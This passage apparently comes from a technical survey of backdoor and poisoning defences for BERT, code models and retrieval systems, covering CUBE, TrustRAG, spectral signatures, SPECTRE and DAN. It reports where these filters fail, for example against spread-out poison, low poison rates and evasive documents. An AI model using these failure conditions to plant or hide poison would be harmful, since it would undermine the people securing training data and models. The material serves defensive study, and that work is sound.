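HDBSCAN removes the need to choose ε. It considers every radius, records how the clusters split and shrink as the radius falls, and keeps the clusters that last longest. Different regions of the data can therefore have different radii, which helps with the uneven class above. The defender still sets a minimum cluster size.

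A simplified calculation on the original 14 reviews shows how this works. Let the minimum cluster size be 3. Each cluster C receives a stability score:

$$S(C) = \sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_x}-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_C}\right)$$

As the radius falls, ε_C is the value at which C first separates from a larger cluster, and ε_x is the value at which point x drops out of C. The second term is zero for the cluster of all 14 reviews, because that cluster exists however large the radius is.

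That cluster splits when the radius falls below 0.8, so its score is 14 × 1.25 = 17.5. The clean cluster forms at that split. It loses its two end points below 0.6 and the other eight below 0.3, for a score of about 17.5. The poisoned cluster lasts until the radius falls below 0.1, when it becomes too small to count. Its score is 4 × (10 − 1.25) = 35. The two smaller clusters together score 52.5, compared with 17.5 for the large one, so HDBSCAN keeps the smaller two.

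The smallest cluster has the highest score because it is so dense, whereas k-means tends to form groups of equal size. HDBSCAN is therefore well suited to finding a few poisoned samples that a shared trigger has pulled close together.

HDBSCAN works less well when the poisoned reviews are spread out. Schubert and colleagues point out that it has no border points, so only core points belong to a cluster at any given radius. When the four poisoned reviews are 0.5 apart, at most two of them are core points at any radius that separates them from the clean ones, so they never form a cluster of three. DBSCAN could still find all four with a well-chosen ε. Schubert and colleagues also note that the loss of contrast in high dimensions affects HDBSCAN too, so it doesn't remove the need for UMAP.

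### CUBE: keep the largest cluster

Cui and colleagues wanted a filter for training data that could also handle syntax and style triggers, so they developed CUBE, which applies HDBSCAN to text.

As in activation clustering, the defender first trains a model on the suspect data to obtain embeddings. UMAP compresses the embeddings to ten dimensions, and HDBSCAN clusters them. For each label, the defender keeps only the largest cluster and drops all other samples with that label, including noise points. The defender then trains the final model on the remaining samples.

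This procedure needs no clean reference data and no estimate of p. It drops a cluster whenever a larger one has the same label and, unlike CCA-UD, doesn't test whether the dropped cluster contains poison.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on SST-2 at p = 0.1 with BERT as the model under attack. They randomly chose samples from both classes to poison and gave them all the target label, so some kept their correct label and others received a false one. The oracle column gives the result of a perfect filter.

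| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR with CUBE | ASR with oracle | Clean accuracy with CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (rare word) | 100% | 15.90% | 12.28% | 90.17% |
| AddSent (fixed sentence) | 100% | 24.01% | 15.35% | 90.28% |
| SynBkd (syntax) | 86.08% | 45.61% | 32.46% | 91.32% |
| StyleBkd (style) | 77.30% | 22.43% | 29.02% | 91.27% |

For the rare-word attack, CUBE's ASR is within 4 points of the perfect filter's. The gap is about 9 points for the fixed-sentence attack and 13 for the syntax attack, so some of the syntax poison probably survived. For the style attack, CUBE's ASR is lower than the perfect filter's. The perfect filter already removes all the poison, so this difference must have another cause, such as chance variation between training runs or the loss of some clean samples. Small differences elsewhere in the table may have the same causes.

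With CUBE, BERT's clean accuracy on film reviews stayed within about one point of the undefended models'. On data with no poison, it fell from 91.10% to 90.66%, so losing any clean samples CUBE discarded made little difference.

CUBE's main advantage is on triggers that contain no unusual words. BKI, an older filter that looks for suspicious words in the training data, did as well as CUBE on the rare-word attack, with an ASR of 15.79%. On the syntax attack, CUBE reduced the ASR to 45.61%, while BKI and the three other filters all left it above 88%, slightly higher than with no defence.

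The benchmark's results on other datasets are more mixed. On AG's News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, CUBE cut the ASR of all four attacks to below 6%, about as low as the oracle. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points under the syntax and style attacks, so the filter probably removed useful clean articles as well. On HSOL, a hate-speech dataset, CUBE stopped three of the attacks but left the rare-word attack's ASR at 100%, even though that attack has the crudest trigger and is the kind that had produced a clearly separate cluster on SST-2.

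### What the largest-cluster rule assumes

Cui and colleagues base the rule on the presumption that the data contain fewer poisoned samples than normal ones. For the rule to work, the poisoned set must also be smaller than the largest clean cluster with the same label.

Suppose the positive class has 1,000 clean reviews and 250 poisoned ones, so p = 0.2 within the class. If all the clean reviews form one cluster, CUBE keeps them and removes the poisoned ones. If the clean reviews split by topic into five clusters of 200, the poisoned reviews are the largest cluster, so CUBE keeps them and deletes all 1,000 clean ones.

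If the split is less extreme, with clean reviews forming clusters of 600 and 400, CUBE still removes the poison but also discards the 400, an FRR of 40%. The defender may not notice the loss from accuracy alone if the test set contains mostly reviews like the other 600.

Fine-tuning on sentiment makes such splits less likely, and the small loss of accuracy on SST-2 is consistent with that. This is less certain for datasets with broader classes. Before training the final model, a defender can check how much of each label's data CUBE has removed and read a sample of the discarded texts. A label that has lost most of its data needs a closer look, because the cluster CUBE kept could be the poisoned one.

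### When nearly every document is noise

Researchers have also tried clustering filters on systems that answer questions from documents. Such a system searches a collection for the texts most relevant to a question and gives both the texts and the question to a language model. An attacker who can add false documents to the collection may be able to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. This is knowledge-base poisoning and not a backdoor, because the attacker doesn't alter the model and there is no trigger. The clustering problem is very similar, though, because the defender again hopes that the poison forms a tight group. The ASR here is the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer.

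TrustRAG, a defence against this attack, uses k-means to divide the retrieved documents into two groups and removes any group whose documents are suspiciously similar to each other. It also removes documents that conflict with what the model already knows. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG against false documents designed to avoid forming a tight group. They also replaced k-means with DBSCAN and varied ε. They used Llama-3.1-8B and questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents.

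| ε | Documents classed as noise | Average similarity within clusters | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | no clusters | 37.00% |
| 0.60 | 99.90% | 0.43 | 39.30% |
| 0.70 | 99.80% | 0.38 | 37.60% |
| 0.80 | 99.40% | 0.27 | 38.50% |
| 0.90 | 98.69% | 0.20 | 38.00% |
| 1.00 | 94.77% | 0.06 | 39.10% |

The filter acts only on clusters with a similarity of at least 0.88, and no cluster came close to that. It therefore removed nothing at any radius, and the ASR stayed between 37.00% and 39.30%, compared with 29.10% for the original k-means step. The check against the model's own knowledge probably kept the ASR from going higher, since the same attack reached 75.20% against a defence that only looked for copies of the question.

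Treating noise as poison would have removed between 95% and 100% of the retrieved documents and left the model to answer almost entirely from memory.

Jung and colleagues conclude that spreading the documents apart makes density-based detection much harder. Their sweep supports this only for the radii they tested. Even at the largest radius, DBSCAN labelled almost 95% of the documents as noise, far above the 30% that usually indicates a bad setting. The system also retrieved only five documents per question, which gives any density method very few points from which to estimate density.

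The k-means version had a lower ASR, but it could also remove most of the evidence the model needed. Jung and colleagues measured this on NeoQA, whose questions are about invented news events, so a model can't answer them from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%, compared with 3.28% when the model had no documents at all. On HotpotQA, where the model already knew many of the answers, TrustRAG removed only 12.78% of the documents and accuracy fell from 49.10% to 43.70%.

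The difference is probably because honest articles about the same invented event resemble one another, and the model's training data contains nothing to check them against. Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't solve this. Jung and colleagues tried ten values from 0.10 to 0.99, and even at 0.99 TrustRAG removed 63.87% of the documents and accuracy reached only 12.62%.

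## Spectral signatures: scoring samples along the direction of greatest variance

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a filter that gives every sample in a class a single score and removes the samples with the highest scores. A badly chosen radius or number of clusters can ruin the result of a clustering filter, but this filter forms no clusters. The defender needs no clean reference data and sets only one number, an upper limit on how many samples could be poisoned.

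If the poisoned samples in a class lie far from the clean ones, they increase the variance of the embeddings along the line between the two groups. The defender therefore finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and assumes that it points from the clean samples to the poisoned ones. If the embeddings vary more with something else, such as topic, the filter ranks the samples by that instead and can miss all the poison.

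### How the scoring works

As in activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and sorts the embeddings by label. For each label, the defender then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the mean embedding and subtract it from every embedding, which centres the class on zero.
2. Put the centred embeddings in a matrix with one row per sample and find its top right singular vector, v.
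3. Score each sample by the square of its projection on v.
4. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.

After treating every label, the defender trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The singular vector is simpler than its name suggests. Take any direction in embedding space, written as a vector u of length 1. Projecting a sample on u gives one number, which measures how far the sample lies from the class mean in that direction. The top right singular vector is the direction for which the squares of these numbers add up to the most:

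$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\sum_i \big((x_i-\bar x)\cdot u\big)^2$$

Here x_i is the embedding of sample i and x̄ is the class mean. Statisticians call the same direction the first principal component. The second right singular vector is the direction at right angles to v with the most remaining spread, and so on. The score of a sample is its own term in the sum:

$$\tau_i=\big((x_i-\bar x)\cdot v\big)^2$$

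Suppose a class has five reviews, one of them poisoned, and each embedding has two numbers. The class mean is (5, 3).

| Review | Embedding | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| clean | (4, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| clean | (3, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| clean | (5, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| poisoned | (9, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares add up to 22 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so v is the first axis. The poisoned review has by far the highest score because the mean stays close to the clean majority. A defender who expects one poisoned review removes 1.5 reviews, rounded up to 2. The second one removed is the clean review at (3, 3). It lies on the opposite side of the mean from the poisoned review, but squaring makes the score the same for either side.

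The factor of 1.5 allows for errors in the ranking, but it also means that if the defender has guessed the number of poisoned samples correctly, at least a third of the removed samples are clean, even with a perfect ranking. The loss is larger when the defender doesn't know the target label and has to filter every class. If each of ten classes has 5,000 clean samples and one class also has 250 poisoned ones, the filter removes 3,750 samples, at least 3,500 of them clean, which gives an FRR of at least 7%.

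### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved a lemma about when the ranking works. Let μ_clean and μ_poison be the mean embeddings of the two groups within one class, and let p be the poison rate in that class. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, which mathematicians write as a covariance of at most σ²I. The lemma requires

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

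If this holds, there is a cut-off where less than a share p of the clean samples score above it and less than a share p of the poisoned samples score below it. In a class of 1,000 samples with 50 poisoned (p = 0.05), at most about 47 clean samples would score above the cut-off and at most about two poisoned samples would score below it.

The proof starts from the variance of the mixed class. Along any direction u, this variance is the average variance within the two groups plus a term for the distance between their means:

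$$p(1-p)\,\big((\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}})\cdot u\big)^2$$

The first part can't exceed σ². If the means are far enough apart, the second part dominates, and v must point roughly along the line between the means. Under the lemma's condition, at least two thirds of the squared distance remains after projection on v, so the projected means are at least 2σ/√p apart. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then limits how many samples can cross that gap.

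| p | Distance that the lemma requires |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 11σ |
| 1% | about 24σ |
| 0.1% | about 77σ |

These distances are sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality must hold even for the worst-case distribution. If both groups are normally distributed with variance σ² in every direction, and the class has many samples, a distance of 6σ is enough at p = 5%. A cut-off 3σ from the class mean would then misplace less than half a percent of each group. The poison can therefore be detectable even when the gap is smaller than the lemma requires.

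The lemma also uses a single σ for all directions, so the direction with the most variance determines the required distance, even if it has nothing to do with the backdoor. A version for finite datasets raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires more samples as the number of embedding dimensions grows or p shrinks. A defender can't check whether the data meets the conditions of either version, because that would require knowing which samples are poisoned.

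### The first tests, on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with triggers such as a single coloured pixel or a small X. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images with false labels to a class of 5,000. On their main network, a ResNet, the filter left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images. With 250, it usually left fewer than 15, and at worst 57. After retraining, the ResNet's ASR was always within 1.5 points of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. Even with 57 poisoned images left, retraining cut the ASR from 74% to 2%. On a second network, a VGG, the filter left 23 of 500 in one test.

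The singular values, which measure the spread along each singular vector, support the explanation. For clean cats, the largest was 1,017 and the second largest 892. Adding poisoned cars to the class created a new dominant direction, raising the largest value to 1,884 but the second only to 1,031. The filter could detect no such signal in the raw images, and neither the length of the embeddings nor their projection on a random direction separated clean from poisoned samples well.

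Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class to test whether a more varied class would weaken the filter. The filter still removed every poisoned car image from that class. As with the merged digits in the activation-clustering tests, though, this experiment may understate the problem that varied classes pose for text.

These results date from 2018 and cover simple triggers with false labels. Later tests on the same dataset were much less favourable.

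### When topic varies more than the backdoor

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 film reviews in a class are poisoned, so p = 0.1. Along one direction of the embedding, the reviews vary by topic, with a variance of 25. Along another, the backdoor direction, the means of the clean and poisoned reviews are 10 apart, and the variance within each group is 1. The means are therefore ten standard deviations apart, so a defender who looked along this direction could separate the groups almost perfectly.

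The gap between the means adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance along the backdoor direction, for a total of 10. The variance along the topic direction is still 25, because both groups cover the same topics. The top singular vector therefore points along the topic direction. The filter removes the 150 reviews with the most unusual topics, and about 15 of them are poisoned, as in a random draw. The remaining 850 reviews include about 85 poisoned ones, so p is still 0.1.

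The lemma doesn't cover this case. With σ² = 25 and p = 0.1, it requires the means to be about 39 apart, and they are only 10 apart.

The result can also change abruptly with p. If the means are 20 apart, the variance along the backdoor direction is 37 at p = 0.1, so v aligns with that direction and the filter works. At p = 0.05 the variance is only 20, so v aligns with the topic direction instead, and the filter finds almost none of the poisoned reviews, although they are just as far from the clean ones as before.

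*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports similar drops on CIFAR-10. Against one clean-label attack, spectral signatures removed all 250 poisoned images, but only one when there were 125. With 125 poisoned images and no defence, the attack had an ASR of 84%. Against an attack with a single-pixel trigger and false labels, the filter removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250 and none of 125.

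In that last case the defence may have made the attack more effective. The filter discarded about 187 clean images and no poisoned ones, which raised p, and the ASR rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. However, Hayase and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, so part of the increase could be chance.

### Whitening the embeddings with SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues' solution is to rescale the embeddings before looking for the direction of greatest variance. If the defender knew how much the clean samples vary in each direction, they could whiten the embeddings by dividing by the clean standard deviation in that direction. The clean samples would then have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a much larger variance in any direction would probably come from the poison.

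The difficulty is that the defender has only the mixed data. Whitening with the variance of the whole class would hide the backdoor, as the review example shows:

| Direction | Clean variance | Variance of the whole class | After whitening with the clean variance | After whitening with the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| topic | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| backdoor | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Whitening with the variance of the clean reviews makes the backdoor direction stand out, and the average score is then 82 for poisoned reviews and 2 for clean ones. If the variance of the whole class is used instead, every direction has equal variance after whitening, so the top singular vector is arbitrary. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that for some datasets, filtering doesn't reduce the share of poisoned samples with either ordinary whitening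 or no whitening.

SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean covariance, one that a minority of bad samples can't distort much. It starts with the covariance of all samples and checks whether the data look like a bell curve with that covariance. In the example they don't, because along the backdoor direction 90% of the reviews sit close together and 10% sit far out on one side. The algorithm drops the samples that fit worst, recalculates the covariance and repeats until the remaining samples fit.

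Hayase and colleagues compared the three options on CIFAR-10, keeping the rest of their method unchanged. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel, 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| one pixel, 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| striped pattern, 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| striped pattern, 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |

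Ordinary whitening did better in these tests than one might expect from the theory. Poisoned samples can lie unusually far from the mean overall even when no single direction stands out, and the scoring method could use some of that distance.

That scoring method replaces the squared projection on v with a weighted mix of directions:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde x_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde x_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

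Here x̃_i is a whitened embedding and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened embeddings. If α is 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the directions with the most variance count for more, until only the top one matters. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4.

Neither scoring by the top direction alone nor counting all directions equally was reliable. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in place, because the poisoned images varied so much among themselves that the top direction was 36 degrees off the line joining the clean and poisoned groups. With 62 poisoned images spread over three trigger pixels, counting all directions equally left 22. An intermediate setting, α = 4, left none in the first case and 5 in the second.

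### What SPECTRE needs

SPECTRE still needs an estimate of p, both to whiten the data and to decide how many samples to remove. The number of samples required for the robust estimate also grows with the square of the embedding's length. The network in these tests produced 4,096 numbers per image, but each class had only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE keeps only the top k singular vectors before whitening.

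If k is too small, the vectors kept may not include the backdoor direction. If k is too large, the data include directions where the clean samples don't follow a bell curve, and the covariance estimate fails. One attack with 500 poisoned images required a k of at most 55, while another with 31 required at least 85. Hayase and colleagues run the filter for many values of k and keep the value that gives the whitened data the highest average score. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. With k fixed at 20, the average was 77%, and in the worst case the filter found none of the poison.

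The same average score can identify the target label, since it tends to be highest for the poisoned class. This method identified the right class for every attack with an ASR above 33%.

The bell-curve assumption could be a bigger problem for text. If 5% of the positive reviews are about opera and the rest are about films, the robust estimator may discard the opera reviews as contamination. Whitening would then amplify the difference between opera and film reviews, and the filter could remove the opera reviews instead of the poisoned ones.

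SPECTRE sometimes failed even on images. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with other pairs of classes. With a single trigger pixel, the filter always removed at least 94% of the poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images divided among three trigger pixels, it removed at least 108 for four pairs, but none for two pairs and only one for another. For that last pair, the attack success rate after retraining was 67%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images in an earlier layer, so they could no longer be told apart in the layer examined.

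*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic datasets that stand in for much larger ones. The filter found the poison in a set made from photographs of house numbers but couldn't separate it in one made from CIFAR-10, even though the testers had specified which class to inspect.

### Poison without a visible trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that were harder to detect because they had correct labels and no visible trigger. The trigger appeared only when the model was in use. Across ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the trigger changed the classifier's answer for about 56% of images on average.

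In each test, the target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. Saha and colleagues specified which class to inspect, and the filter removed the 135 images with the highest scores. It removed no poisoned images for eight of the ten pairs, and removed 55 and 8 for the other two.

A random choice of 135 images would have included about 15 poisoned ones, so for most pairs the filter did worse than chance. The poisoned images must have been close to the middle of the class along v, and the filter removed unusual clean images instead. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the clean and poisoned images being hardly separated.

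In this test, Saha and colleagues trained only the last layer of the network. The embeddings came from the fixed layers before it, so training could not amplify the trigger in them. The test is therefore strong evidence against using the filter when someone adapts only the last layer of a downloaded model, but weaker evidence about models whose layers are all trained on poisoned data.

### Several directions for code models

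Researchers have tested spectral signatures extensively on models that read or write code. Improta points out that embeddings of code tend to vary more than those of images, and that a backdoor's effect may not lie along a single direction.

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) studied models that read the body of a function and predict its name. The triggers were pieces of dead code, which never run and so don't change what the program does. Some attacks inserted the same piece every time, and others varied it randomly. In the simplest attacks, the goal was for the model to predict the same name for every function that contained a trigger.

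The filter had to change in two ways. The models produce a sequence of words, so there are no classes to sort the samples into, and the defender centres and scores the whole dataset together. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also found that the top singular vector alone was often not enough, so they used the top k:

$$s(x)=\big\lVert (R(x)-\hat R)\,V^{\top}\big\rVert_2$$

R(x) is the embedding of sample x, R̂ is the mean embedding and the rows of V are the top k right singular vectors. The score is the sample's distance from the mean, measured only in those k directions. With k = 1, this score ranks the samples exactly as the original method does. A trigger that changes the structure of the code may affect many directions, so using more of them can help. In several tests, recall (the share of poisoned samples removed) was low at k = 1 and much higher at larger values. It didn't rise steadily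 with k, though, and the final choice was k = 10.

The choice of embedding made an even bigger difference. One option was the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. The other was the context vectors, each combining the parts of the input that the model uses for one word of its answer. Each sample has several context vectors, so its score is the highest of their scores.

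The table shows results on Java code for attacks with a single target name. Each cell gives the recall, followed by the ASR after retraining. The sequence model takes code as a string of tokens, and the tree model takes paths through the code's syntax tree as input.

| Model and trigger | p | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequence model, same code | 1% | 99.6%, ASR 0% | 0%, ASR 99.9% |
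| sequence model, varied code | 1% | 3.9%, ASR 97.6% | 0%, ASR 98.0% |
| sequence model, varied code | 5% | 99.9%, ASR 0% | 100%, ASR 0% |
| tree model, same code | 1% | 0%, ASR 92.2% | 64.5%, ASR 88.6% |
| tree model, varied code | 5% | 6.0%, ASR 97.9% | 96.0%, ASR 31.6% |

For the sequence model at p = 1%, only the encoder output worked, and only when the trigger was always the same. For the tree model, the encoder output was nearly useless, probably because it is a plain average over all the paths. A defender who used the same type of embedding for both models would have missed almost all the poisoned samples in at least one of them.

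In the last row, removing 96% of the poisoned samples left a backdoor that still worked on nearly a third of triggered inputs. The Java dataset has about 490,000 training samples, so about 1,000 of the roughly 26,000 poisoned ones remained.

### How to set the parameters

Later studies of code models mostly copied this setup, using k = 10 and removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, and many concluded that spectral signatures worked poorly. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether these settings caused the poor results.

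In Le and colleagues' main experiment, the models write a one-sentence summary of a Python function. The backdoor made them describe any function containing the trigger as loading safely from disk. Le and colleagues used three triggers: a fixed piece of code, randomly varied code, and variable names tailored to each function. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data with each trigger, which gave nine attacks. Before filtering, all nine had an ASR of 100%.

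They tried 28 versions of the filter against each attack, combining seven values of k from 1 to 50, embeddings from two code models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data. They retrained the model and measured the ASR for each of the 252 combinations of attack and filter version, which took 1,260 hours in total on Nvidia A100 chips. The table gives the ASR with the usual setting, then with the best of the 28.

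| Trigger | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed code | 0%, 0% | 98.25%, 28.07% | 100%, 42.11% |
| varied code | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4.29% | 100%, 99.02% |
| tailored names | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 38.95%, 13.68% |

The best setting beat the usual one in five of the nine cases, by an average of 50 points. (Le and colleagues report about 42, apparently because they count a sixth case in which both settings reached 0%.) The best settings are an optimistic benchmark because Le and colleagues chose them after measuring the ASR with the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. A defender could easily choose a worse setting.

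The filter did best at the lowest poison rate, probably because of the amount of data removed. At p = 1%, removing 10% of the data takes out ten times as many samples as there are poisoned ones, so even a mediocre ranking can catch nearly all of them. At p = 10%, the same removal catches every poisoned sample only if the ranking is perfect. The defender loses at least 9% of the clean samples at p = 1%, though the quality of the summaries changed by only about one point on a 100-point scale.

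At p = 1%, the average ASR after filtering was 98% when the filter used fewer than 10 vectors (k < 10) and 11% when it used 10 or more. This fits the variance formula. When p is small, the backdoor adds little variance, so its direction may rank well below the top few, and a filter with a small k misses it. For higher poison rates, Le and colleagues recommend a k of 3 or less, but the evidence is much weaker. At p = 5%, the averages were 76% for small k and 82% for large k, each with a margin of error above 10 points. At p = 10%, they were 90% and 92%.

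CodeBERT's embeddings worked better against fixed and varied code, while CodeT5's worked better against tailored names. Against fixed code at p = 10%, the ASR after filtering was 42% with CodeBERT's embeddings at their best and 100% with CodeT5's.

The average attack success rate was 67% when the filter removed 15% of the data and 78% when it removed 10%, but in some cases removing less worked better.

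The right k depends on p, which the defender usually doesn't know. Le and colleagues suggest a rough test for a defender whose test data come from the same source as the training data. If both sets contain poison, the attacker's answer counts as correct on poisoned test samples, which inflates the model's score. A clean model scored 17.7 out of 100. Scores were about 26 with 10% poison in both sets, and between 17.4 and 19.5 with 1%. A score far above published results therefore suggests a high poison rate, but a normal score doesn't rule out a low one.

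### Recall is a poor guide to safety

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers have often compared filters by recall alone. Le and colleagues checked how well recall predicts the drop in ASR. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.31 across all their tests. At p = 5% and p = 10%, it was close to zero.

The share of clean samples in the data the filter keeps was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. Suppose a filter removes 15% of 10,000 samples with 90% recall. At p = 10%, it leaves 100 poisoned samples among 8,500, so 98.8% of the remaining data are clean. At p = 1%, it leaves only 10, and 99.9% are clean. Recall is the same in both cases, although the second dataset is much safer.

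This measure is useful for researchers comparing filters on data they poisoned themselves. A defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can calculate neither this measure nor recall.

A backdoor may survive even when almost all the remaining samples are clean. Le and colleagues also tested a small version (1.5 billion parameters) of Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer code model. They used p = 1%, partly because of evidence that large models need only a near-constant number of poisoned samples. Raising k from 10 to 50 cut the ASR from 100% to 50% for varied code and from 25% to 12.5% for tailored names. For fixed code, it stayed at 100%, although 99.9% of the remaining data were clean. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from as few as eight test inputs, and the improvements are uncertain.

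Le and colleagues examined the functions with tailored names to see why the filter misses some samples. With CodeBERT's embeddings, the poisoned functions it missed were longer than those it caught (an average of 164 tokens against 126 at p = 5%) and had more branches and loops. With CodeT5's embeddings, the missed functions were shorter and simpler than the caught ones. Ordinary properties of the code seem to affect the scores in both models, much as topic does in the review example.

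## Measuring an input's distance from clean text at run time

Activation clustering, CUBE and spectral signatures all filter training data, so they can't help someone who downloads a finished model and has to judge new inputs one at a time. Clustering needs more than one input, but the user can measure how far a single input's embedding lies from those of a small set of clean texts and reject the input if the distance is unusually large.

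Chen and colleagues measured how well each of BERT's layers separates triggered inputs from clean ones. They also built DAN (distance-based anomaly score), a detector that scores an input by its distance from clean text. DAN missed very few triggered inputs in its first tests but did much worse in later ones, some of which used the same model and dataset.

### Distance in units of normal variation

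Clean texts vary far more in some directions than in others, but ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats every direction alike. DAN therefore uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much clean texts normally vary in that direction.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The clean negative reviews have their mean at (0, 0) and the clean positive reviews at (20, 0). In both classes the first number has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. Two new inputs arrive:

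| Input | Embedding | Nearest class mean | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unusually long clean review | (−8, 0) | negative | 8 | 64/25 = 2.56 |
| triggered review | (20, 5) | positive | 5 | 25/1 = 25 |

The clean review looks more suspicious than the triggered one by Euclidean distance. Its Mahalanobis distance is ordinary, though, because clean reviews often lie that far out along the first axis, while the triggered review is five standard deviations from the mean along the second. If the clean embeddings follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6, so a cut-off there would accept the clean review and reject the triggered one.

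*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains why Mahalanobis distance suits bell-shaped data. The negative log probability of a point is half its squared distance plus a constant, so the texts with the largest distances are the least probable.

### How DAN scores an input

The user first runs the clean texts through the model and records the CLS vector f_i(x) at every layer i. For each layer, the user computes the mean of each class j and one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

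$$c_i^j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x\in D^j} f_i(x),\qquad \Sigma_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{x\in D^j}\big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)\big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)^{\top}$$

D^j holds the N_j clean texts of class j, and N is the total number of clean texts. Chen and colleagues used one covariance matrix for all classes because separate matrices might overfit such a small set. They also tried separate matrices and saw no significant change.

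When a new input x arrives, DAN computes its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean at each layer:

$$M_i(x)=\min_{j}\,\big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)$$

Distances at different layers aren't directly comparable, so DAN rescales each one by the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of the distances of clean texts at that layer. The final score is the largest rescaled value:

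$$S(x)=\max_{i}\,\frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the clean distances at layer 6 average 800 with a standard deviation of 100, and those at layer 12 average 900 with a standard deviation of 300. An input with a distance of 1,300 at layer 6 scores 5 there, and a distance of 1,500 at layer 12 gives it a score of 2. If the other ten layers score about 0, the maximum is 5 but the mean over all twelve is only about 0.6, so averaging would hide the anomaly.

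The class means and covariance come from 80% of the clean texts, and μ_i and σ_i from the other 20%. Texts used to fit the covariance lie closer to the centre than new ones, so reusing them would make the threshold too strict. The user then picks a threshold that rejects 5% of clean validation texts.

DAN needs only the single pass through the model that classification already requires. STRIP makes 20 passes in the same comparison, ONION runs a second language model on the input once for every word, and RAP needs two passes after a separate tuning step.

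### Why one layer isn't enough

The measure that Chen and colleagues used to compare BERT's layers is called layer-wise AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}_i=P\big(M_i(x_{\text{clean}})<M_i(x_{\text{triggered}})\big)$$

The table gives it in per cent (50 is chance) for five attacks on BERT, trained on SST-2.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare word | 54.47 | 93.25 | 100.00 | 99.95 |
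| fixed sentence | 49.96 | 89.72 | 99.86 | 75.21 |
| RIPPLES | 50.57 | 99.23 | 84.77 | 51.79 |
| layer-wise poisoning | 100.00 | 100.00 | 97.25 | 86.20 |
| embedding poisoning | 99.93 | 99.94 | 96.93 | 78.61 |

Embedding poisoning changes only the trigger word's vector, so the anomaly is present from the first layer. Layer-wise poisoning trains the early layers to respond to the trigger as well. In an ordinary rare-word attack, the early layers respond to the trigger as they would to any other unusual word, and the anomaly builds up in later layers. For four of the five attacks, the anomaly then fades towards the last layer, possibly because only the label matters there and the classifier places all "positive" inputs in much the same region.

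A user who doesn't know the attack can't choose the right layer in advance. Chen and colleagues tested the wrong layer and other ways of combining layers. Each cell gives the FAR when the threshold is set to reject 5% of clean validation texts.

| Layers used | Rare word | Fixed sentence | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
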